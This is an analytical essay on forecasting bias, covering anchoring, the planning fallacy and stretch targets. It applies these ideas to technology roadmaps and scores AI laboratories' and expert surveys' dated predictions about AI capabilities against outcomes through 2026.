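Roadmap writers may correct dates too little in later editions, because people who start from a given number tend to stay close to it. Psychologists call this anchoring. In an experiment that Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe, estate agents valued a house after visiting it and reading ten pages of information. The experimenters changed only the listing price, by up to 11 percent in either direction, and the agents' valuations rose and fell with it, though the agents insisted that it had made no difference. The date in the last edition gives roadmap writers a similar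 starting point, and small corrections from it would produce the repeated slippage seen with extreme-ultraviolet lithography.

A default date can make a roadmap's dates too early or too late, depending on whether the default was optimistic or cautious, whereas the planning fallacy makes them too early.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

Chip makers' roadmaps in the 1990s predicted that smaller feature sizes would arrive later than they did, because the roadmaps kept to three-year generations, which had been the norm since the 1960s according to the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002). Energy experts expected solar power to stay more expensive than it did, and many AI experts have been too cautious in their forecasts about AI.

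There is also some evidence against a general bias towards early dates. Fye and colleagues found that technology forecasts were as likely to overestimate the time until an event as to underestimate it. This result probably leaves out the most over-optimistic forecasts, as does the similar one from Mullins. Fye and colleagues also found that methods based on expert opinion produced the most forecasts whose events came about, while quantitative methods were better at predicting when. Experts may therefore correctly predict that something will happen but get the year wrong.

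The cautious forecasts mostly concerned a quantity that was already improving, such as feature size or the price of solar modules, and that many competing companies could help improve. The forecasts with dates that were too early more often concerned the first working example of something new. Both groups have exceptions, including clock speed, which had improved for decades before it stalled.

Incentives can favour caution too. A supplier that delivers a part in 2030 may lose a customer if it promised 2028, but will look reliable if it promised 2031. The ITRS editors thought this sort of incentive made their working groups conservative about their own requirements. Publishing an early date is most tempting when the announcement brings an immediate benefit and missing the date does little harm.

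### When a target is worth missing

A company can sensibly set a date it expects to miss, because deadlines affect how fast people work. In a survey by Buehler and colleagues, students said they finished about three quarters of their projects on the day of the deadline. If engineers behave at all similarly, setting a later deadline would delay the product.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can choose between three public target dates for a product. It gains 100 million dollars for each year the product arrives before 2035. It loses money for each year the product arrives after the target, because suppliers have idle equipment and customers lose confidence.

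| Target | Expected arrival | Years late | Net gain if each year late costs $40 million | Net gain if it costs $70 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2033 | 3 | $80 million | −$10 million |
| 2032 | 2034 | 2 | $20 million | −$40 million |
| 2035 | 2035 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If being late costs the company little, its best target is 2030, even though that is the least accurate forecast. Once each year of delay costs more than about 67 million dollars (200/3), the company does better with the accurate date. This calculation leaves out the costs of delay to governments. Agrawal and colleagues point out that governments use such dates to plan roads, budgets and training for drivers who may lose their jobs.

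Rewards for speed may also distort what people believe. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* proposes that people underestimate the work a task will take partly because they enjoy expecting it to be easy, and that they accept somewhat worse planning in return. The theory fits existing experiments in which paying people for accurate predictions reduced the bias and paying them to finish quickly increased it. A company that rewards its engineers for speed may therefore get faster work but less accurate forecasts.

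### How to tell bias from a stretch target

Readers can't tell from a missed date alone whether the people who set it were mistaken, aiming high or misleading them. In Germany, a group of companies was due to start collecting motorway tolls from trucks in January 2003, but the system didn't start working until 2005. Flyvbjerg and colleagues write that the developers had been too optimistic about the software, but at the time politicians and journalists wanted the companies prosecuted for deceiving the government.

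The most useful evidence is what the same people expected privately when they published the date.

| Evidence from the time of publication | Honest optimism | Deliberate stretch target | Strategic misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private forecasts | As early as the published date | Later | Later |
| Internal budgets and contracts | Assume the published date | Allow for delay | Allow for delay |
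| What readers learn | That the authors expect the date | That it is a target, ideally with its odds | That the authors expect the date |

Buehler's students gave their estimates to researchers and had nothing obvious to gain from an early date, so their optimism was honest. The British planner who knew that budgets were too low is an example of misrepresentation. Offering money for accuracy may not distinguish the two, because someone who had exaggerated on purpose would give a later date, and the experiments on the planning fallacy suggest that an honest optimist might too.

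With private forecasts, one can also split the timing error into two parts. If F is the published date, M the median of the authors' private forecasts and A the actual date, then

A − F = (M − F) + (A − M)

Suppose a roadmap says 2020, its authors privately expect 2023, and the capability arrives in 2028. Three years of the eight-year delay were deliberate, and the other five were due to misjudgement or bad luck. We can't tell which from a single case, but if capabilities arrive later on average than the authors privately expected, across many unrelated milestones, then the authors' expectations were biased.

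Neither the ITRS nor ERTRAC published its participants' private forecasts alongside its dates. Either could have collected them by asking each participant an anonymous question before publication.

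## Dates published by AI laboratories and how they have turned out

The AI industry has no consensus roadmap, like those of the chip makers or ERTRAC, for what AI systems should be able to do in each year. Instead, individual companies publish their own dates, choose their own milestones and decide what counts as reaching them.

Some of these dates are official targets, such as OpenAI's goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. Others are official expectations, such as Anthropic's statement to the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Executives have also given many dates in interviews and talks, usually without defining the capability they mean. These remarks can be hard to classify as targets or forecasts, and they may not reflect how the company plans or spends.

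### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced two goals in a livestream on 28 October 2025. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reports them as an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The Information called the announcement a "very specific prediction", while Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, wrote that OpenAI was "tracking toward" both systems. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the dates as internal goals and wrote that the company "may totally fail" to reach them, so it is fairest to score them as targets.

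OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that the company has reached the first goal, the intern, "according to our measurements". OpenAI defined the intern as a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Earlier descriptions of the goal had sounded more demanding. In March 2026, S5 Labs' *OpenAI's Path to Autonomous AI Researchers* (2026) described a system that would work on specific research problems independently from start to finish. Another article from that spring, *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern*, mentioned running experiments autonomously and making small discoveries. Both accounts are second-hand, and human interns also work under direction, so OpenAI's definition is a reasonable reading of "intern". But OpenAI published that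 definition in the same announcement in which it said it had met the goal. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) pointed out that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and graded the result.

Much of the September evidence concerned how heavily researchers used AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step computer tasks. OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Popular AI (2026) noted in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that this measures how long the agents ran, not what they achieved. OpenAI also reported that success rates had risen, but that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

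OpenAI gave more detail on 18 November in a second *Research acceleration* report. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures, which allow a comparison with stricter definitions of an intern. The hours in these figures are estimates of how long a person would need.

| Possible test | OpenAI's figures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can do some tasks of a few days, with human direction | Goal reached, by OpenAI's measurements | Met |
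| Completes most tasks of two to four hours unaided | 46% in October, up from 23% in March | Narrowly missed |
| Completes most tasks of four to eight hours unaided | 35% in October, up from 13% in March | Missed |
| Completes most tasks unaided in every kind of research work | 79% for monitoring training runs, 25% for writing code that runs finished models | Missed |

OpenAI's definition is the easiest to meet because it sets no success rate and allows human help. The rise since March is also hard to interpret because, as OpenAI cautioned, researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. The agents have improved more than the figures indicate if researchers now assign harder work, and less if researchers have learned which tasks to avoid.

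The target was also fairly close to the existing trend. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In late 2025, extending the trend in this measure gave about 16 hours, or two working days, by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly reached this by February 2026, at 14.5 hours, although with an 80 percent success rate it could complete tasks of only one hour. Anyone who extended the trend in October 2025 would have expected something like OpenAI's intern at about the right time. METR's tasks are easier to check than most research work, which may be why OpenAI's own success rates were lower.

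### The automated researcher due in 2028

The second goal is still unresolved, with about 15 months left. In 2025, TechCrunch quoted a definition of the automated researcher as a "system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects". In September 2026, OpenAI described it as able to work "under human supervision" and said the company was making strong progress. The new wording would make it easier to declare success in 2028, although the supervision may be a safety precaution rather than a sign of weaker ability.

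In September, OpenAI's staff still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that in November OpenAI still considered people central to AI development.

Between March and October, the chance that an agent would complete a four-to-eight-hour task unaided rose from 13 to 35 percent, which means the odds of success grew by a factor of 3.6. If the odds kept growing at that rate, the success rate would be about 66 percent in May 2027 and 87 percent that December. This rough extrapolation assumes that researchers keep assigning similar tasks, and finishing a day's work reliably is much easier than running a research project that lasts months.

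### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

In a March 2025 submission to the White House science office, Anthropic wrote, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, collects the properties that Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said such systems would have. The table compares these properties with the evidence in early December 2026.

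| Property of powerful AI | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | AI systems have proved long-open theorems, but nobody has shown this level across most fields |
| Uses text, sound, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet with more skill than the best people | Systems can use most of these, with uneven skill |
| Works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks | True of some tasks; OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks unaided |
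| Can run as millions of copies, at 10 to 100 times human speed | No published count settles this |

Redwood drew from this description three abilities that outsiders could look for. Powerful AI should be able to do virtually all AI research without people, virtually all the remote scientific research at most companies or laboratories in most relevant fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. Redwood would count the expectation as clearly false if AI obviously had none of these abilities by the start of July 2027.

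Anthropic gave no probability for its forecast, so Redwood took "we expect" to mean about 50 percent. Redwood's own estimate was 6 percent. It criticised Anthropic for making no intermediate forecasts, so it reconstructed milestones itself by working backwards from powerful AI in March 2027. Anthropic never endorsed these milestones.

| Date | Redwood's milestone | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Engineers work 1.8 times as fast; AI completes most one-day tasks | Anthropic staff reported about 2 times; OpenAI's agents completed 13% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided |
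| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; AI completes most two-week tasks | An estimate of more than 2 times, based on code volume at Anthropic |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast; AI completes most tasks that take many months | Anthropic staff reported 12 times in October; OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | No laboratory had announced this by early December |

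Anthropic was ahead of the schedule on reported speed, while OpenAI was far behind it on work completed without help. Part of the gap may come from comparing two different companies. People can also work much faster even with a system that needs frequent correction, so a large speed-up doesn't require much autonomy.

The reported speeds may also be too high. In a forum discussion started by wunan in spring 2026, a commenter did not believe the staff's reported doubling because an earlier METR study had found that people overestimate how much AI speeds up their work. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic staff survey in May and concluded that it provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed.

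It is too early to know whether the expectation will prove correct. If powerful AI arrives in March 2028, a year after Redwood's assumed date, the waiting-time ratio will be 1.5, similar to the ratio for Buehler's students.

### An outside measurement at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides better evidence about Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and held about 15 interviews. They compared the current rate of improvement with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

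| Measure | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |
| Anthropic's combined benchmark score, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same score under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark score with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed, with considerable uncertainty, that AI's own contribution to research explained about 80 percent of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's team was not unanimous about the overall estimate and that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

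The earlier period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would make the later improvement look larger. The research group Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Some of the speed-up therefore probably came from a better type of model rather than from AI doing research.

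METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how far the gains carried over to other work. AP (2026) described the result more broadly, as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Benchmarks are also becoming less informative as models approach the maximum score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

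Doubling the overall rate of progress requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasoning. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If each had contributed half of the earlier growth and computing power kept growing at the same rate, better methods would have to arrive three times as fast to double the total:

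0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2

If methods had contributed two thirds, they would have to arrive 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens this to a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up AI caused. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

rate of finding methods ∝ √(labour × computing power)

If computing power stays the same, labour has to increase 4 to 9 times, which is the square of 2 to 3. New methods also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final guess is about 10 times.

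Cotra's result is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported, but the agreement is weak evidence. The staff figure came from informal emoji polls, and Cotra's result depends heavily on the assumed formula. If labour mattered more than computing power, researchers would need a smaller speed-up. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

METR also found that AI still needed people's help to produce major advances in the core parts of model training, although Anthropic's staff described early signs that this might soon change. Redwood's first test requires AI to do virtually all of this research, so Anthropic's systems would have to advance from assisting researchers in October 2026 to replacing them by July 2027. Cotra argues that a simple extrapolation could predict such a jump, because each improvement in AI speeds up the next. The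 extrapolation fails if a shortage of computing power or good ideas slows the process.

### How much code AI writes

In March 2025, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90 percent of the code "in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all" of it. The first prediction was therefore due by September 2025 and the second by March 2026.

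Amodei did not specify whose code he meant. His 90 percent forecast was wrong if it covered all software. In April 2025, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that well over 30 percent of the company's new code involved AI suggestions that engineers had accepted. Most companies had adopted the tools less thoroughly than Google.

In October 2025, Amodei said the forecast had come true at Anthropic. Redwood judged that it had not, although AI probably wrote most of the code that staff added to the company's products and an even larger share of throwaway scripts. Both could be reporting the facts accurately, because counting throwaway scripts raises the percentage.

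METR researcher Kwa (2026) cites Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If this figure is per person and each person still wrote as much by hand as before, handwritten code would be one eighth of the total, or 12.5 percent, and AI would have written the other 87.5 percent. The AI share would be higher if people wrote less by hand, which is likely. The 90 percent figure was therefore probably true at Anthropic by mid-2026, but this doesn't show whether it was true by September 2025.

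The forecast that AI would write "essentially all" code is harder to score, because "may" gives no probability and Anthropic has not published a measured share for March 2026. The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how useful the AI is. Redwood notes that Anthropic's employees reported working only 20 to 40 percent faster in 2025, when AI already wrote much of their code. Kwa calculates that the eightfold increase in code volume implies researchers more than doubled their output, if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

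### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind's leaders have mostly given later dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. In March 2025, its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, expected AGI in five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. In a safety paper the following month, Google DeepMind described powerful AI by 2030 as plausible, which is too weak a claim to score as right or wrong.

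In October 2023, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028, using a less demanding definition based on the tasks that people can typically do. He had given about the same date more than a decade earlier, so his forecast has barely moved, which is unusual for one made so far ahead. But a single outcome can't show whether 50 percent was the right probability.

In April 2024, Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, gave a much earlier date, saying that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive in 2025, or within two years. It had not arrived by April 2026. Tesla, another company he runs, had also missed its dates for self-driving cars.

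### The record so far

OpenAI also published a forecast that turned out too cautious. In November 2025, it wrote that it expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. AI systems were already proving long-open theorems in 2026, so in mathematics the second date was up to two years too late.

| Statement | Made | Deadline | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
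| Legg: 50% chance of AGI | October 2023 | 2028 | Does the intellectual tasks people typically can | Unresolved |
| Musk: AI smarter than any human | April 2024 | End of 2025 to April 2026 | None agreed | Missed; at least 8 months late |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | June to September 2025 | Share of new code | Disputed at Anthropic; missed elsewhere |
| Amodei: AI may write essentially all code | March 2025 | March 2026 | Share of new code | No measured share |
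| Anthropic: powerful AI | March 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Redwood's three abilities | Unresolved |
| Hassabis: AGI | March 2025 | 2030 to 2035 | Matches the full range of human abilities | Unresolved |
| OpenAI: research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | OpenAI's definition of September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's measurements |
| OpenAI: automated AI researcher | October 2025 | March 2028 | Delivers larger research projects autonomously | Unresolved |
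| OpenAI: very small discoveries | November 2025 | 2026 | Any new result | Met |
| OpenAI: more significant discoveries | November 2025 | 2028 and beyond | Any important new result | Met early, at least in mathematics |

Six of the ten statements now have a result or a deadline that has passed. Three came true, one failed, and whether the two about code came true depends on definitions and missing data. Six is too few to calculate a meaningful hit rate, and the statements are well-known examples rather than a systematic sample. All three that came true are OpenAI's, and two of them concern "discoveries", a word that can cover a very wide range of results.

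The four unresolved statements are the most ambitious, so scoring only the resolved ones would give little evidence about whether laboratories can forecast the arrival of AI that replaces researchers or matches people in all areas.

### Commercial interest and inside knowledge

AI companies have strong reasons to publish early dates. Bellan notes that OpenAI announced its research goals on the day it completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise money. Its plans for computing power came to $1.4 trillion, and investors are more likely to fund that if an automated researcher is two and a half years away than twenty. Anthropic's submission to the White House asked for tighter controls on chip exports and much more electricity for AI. A near date made these proposals more persuasive, as it did ERTRAC's request for research funds.

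A company may also have reasons to understate what its systems can already do. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress, defined as roughly doubling the fastest earlier rate. In the public version of an August 2026 document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

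Anthropic may have been cautious about an uncertain number. Cotra quotes a November securities filing in which the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, basing this judgment on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

Staff at these companies also have information that outsiders lack, because they use models months before release and some models never become public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised one estimate of the company's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Mowshowitz argues that outsiders should have given insiders' warnings more weight. The insiders were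 closer on this question, although Greenblatt's doubts about powerful AI by early 2027 may still prove right.

Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a slowdown and mandatory safety rules as the company announced its research intern. Such a call doesn't help OpenAI sell AI, which makes it less likely that the dates are only marketing. But people can sincerely believe a date and still be wrong, as the students in Buehler's experiments were.

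Outsiders can't yet check much of the laboratories' internal evidence. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster, and METR warned that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. In November, OpenAI renewed a proposal that laboratories publish regular indicators of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These would help outsiders judge whether OpenAI meets its March 2028 target, especially if OpenAI also published a definition of an automated researcher well before the deadline, with a required success rate and a limit on human help.

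## Expert surveys and forecasting panels on AI

Surveys and forecasting panels collect forecasts from people who mostly have no product to announce. Each respondent gives probabilities, such as a 50% chance that AI can do something by 2040, usually without conferring with the others. The organisers then take an average or a median, so a survey would count the doubts that dropped out of the 1994 chip roadmap. Respondents also don't commit to making their forecasts come true. Someone who expects robots to fold laundry by 2030 probably won't build one, so these forecasts are less likely than a roadmap's targets to be self-fulfilling.

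### Three surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and various co-authors have surveyed AI researchers three times. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, sent in 2016 to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third, which covered six publication venues and paid each participant 50 dollars.

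The main question is when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", whether or not companies adopt them. Another question is when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Each respondent gives three probabilities, each paired with a year. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's answers, average the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50 percent.

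| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| 10% chance, all tasks | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance, all tasks | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance, all occupations | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance, all occupations | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI to perform all tasks hardly changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier in the following year, after the release of ChatGPT. Respondents' forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. Across the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 tasks it moved later.

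A separate survey in late 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), also gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060. It recontacted some of the 2016 respondents, whose combined estimate had moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was too small for that shift to be statistically significant, but there is no sign that these researchers anticipated the progress of the next few years.

Low response rates matter if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Grace and colleagues found that industry researchers were 61 percent as likely to respond as the average researcher. The surveys therefore underrepresent the people most likely to have seen unreleased models, much as ERTRAC's working group lacked robotaxi companies.

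### Tasks or occupations

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every occupation too. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 104 years later in the 2022 survey and 69 years later in the 2023 survey.

Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap between the forecasts for tasks and those for all occupations. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, then named a job that machines would take over last. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. Some respondents may also have imagined companies replacing their staff, despite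 the instruction to ignore adoption.

A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents gave the year when they thought the chance would reach 50 percent, and the other half gave the probability for set years, such as 20 years ahead. The first group put a 50 percent chance of AI being able to do all tasks 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two. Quoting 2047 as what AI researchers expect hides that the same population would have said 2040, 2057 or 2116 if asked in other ways.

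### Tasks that have since been reached

The surveys' questions about single tasks are easier to score. A task counts as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year, so a public demonstration may come somewhat after the task becomes feasible. Nobody ran an official test for most of the tasks, and the arrival dates below are approximate.

| Task | Survey | Median date | First reached | Timing error |
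|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker at the level of a world champion | 2016 | 2020 | 2019 (Pluribus) | −1 year |
| Readable Python code for simple algorithms | 2016 | 2024 | 2021 (Codex) | −3 years |
| High-school history essay with a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | 2023 (GPT-4) | −3 years |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2016 | 2050 | 2025 (DeepSeekMath-V2) | −25 years |
| Fold laundry as fast as a shop employee | 2016 | 2022 | Robots were still slower in 2025 | At least +3 years |
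| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | 2026 | −24 years |

Most of these tasks were achieved earlier than forecast, but the table is biased toward that result because a task forecast for 2050 can't yet be late. The laundry forecast shows that the 2016 respondents were not cautious about everything.

The order in which capabilities arrived is better evidence of what the respondents misjudged. In 2023, they expected machines to be able to wire a new house in 2040, ten years before machines could solve a famous mathematical problem, but the mathematics came first. When asked which jobs would be among the last to be automated, respondents most often named jobs in the category "Computer and Mathematical". They may have been thinking of their own work, whose difficulties they knew best.

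### A famous problem, 24 years early

The survey gave any of the seven Millennium Prize problems as an example of a long-standing problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each. One is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

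The forecast wait from the 2023 survey was 27 years, but the actual wait was three, a waiting-time ratio of 0.11. No other forecast in this comparison of chips, cars and AI overestimated the wait by as much.

But the survey question was about a system that could solve such a problem "without more input from humans", and Alpöge had guided the search. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered it from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. An earlier result fits the wording better. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents an internal system's proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports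 that the company set its model to work on all six problems still open and ran up to 10,000 agents for about 88 hours. Taking a list of problems and solving one is almost exactly the task in the survey. Alpöge's collaborator Tristan Buckmaster objected that OpenAI had started only after hearing of their work on closely related problems. Whichever of the two results counts, the survey's milestone was reached in 2026.

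Forecasters surveyed much closer to the event also missed it. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier contests. In its *Wave 2* (2025), a survey from August and September 2025, 277 experts gave a 10 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, a 20 percent chance by 2030, and a 60 percent chance by 2040.

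Many of the sceptics based their estimates on the past record, since mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years. That is 4 percent a year, or about 8 percent over two years, so the median expert answered almost as if AI would leave the rate unchanged. Others pointed out that the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, so their low numbers were partly forecasts of when the committee would award the prize. The more confident respondents often cited Google DeepMind's statement of January 2025 that it was within about a year and a half of solving one of the problems. The solution took 20 months and came from a different company, but DeepMind's forecast was still much better than the panel's.

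The solution of the Navier–Stokes problem did not change minds much. Williams reports that superforecasters on the panel afterwards gave only a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament

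A tournament lets organisers compare groups on identical questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats to humanity, and some questions had near-term deadlines. Unlike most survey respondents, participants could debate and try to persuade one another. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, whose outcomes are known.

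Three of the AI questions were about standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

| Outcome | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
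| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all of them would happen. They weren't independent, because better language models produced all four. The chance of all four still can't exceed the lowest probability each group gave to any one of them, which was 2.3 percent for the superforecasters and 8.6 percent for the experts. The experts were clearly closer, but the four outcomes are closer to one surprise than to four because they share a cause.

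Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, but the superforecasters were more accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Superforecasters seem to have expected less change whatever the subject, which made them more accurate on hydrogen but less accurate on AI. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

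Individual participants in both groups were no more accurate than two simple rules, predicting that nothing would change and predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to its questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. In the energy forecasts, models based on past costs also did better than experts.

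Participants' accuracy on the near-term questions did not correlate with their views on the long-term risks, so a reader can't use the accuracy scores to decide whose forecasts for 2100 to believe.

### What the panel expected in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. One question defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, they expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065.

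The 2050 date is easy to misread, because it leaves out the 20 percent of cases in which the panel never agrees. Combining the two medians gives

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

so the chance of agreement by 2050 is only about 40 percent. It reaches 50 percent in about 2057, if one draws a straight line between the panel's dates for 50 and 75 percent.

The question is also about what panellists will say, which is not quite the same as what AI will do. The Forecasting Research Institute had already confused the two in the panel's first report, which presented forecasts of how panellists would judge AI progress as probabilities of the progress itself. Readers noticed the error, and the institute corrected the report and the post, according to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

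The near-term forecasts soon looked too low. One question was about METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

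Experts expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, while superforecasters expected it to do so in 2028. Getting from 1.5 to 8 hours takes 2.4 doublings. METR estimates that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and at that pace they would reach eight hours in September 2027. The experts' date implies a doubling time of at least 18 months. They may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, such as limits on computing power, but it would have to begin almost immediately for their forecast to be right.

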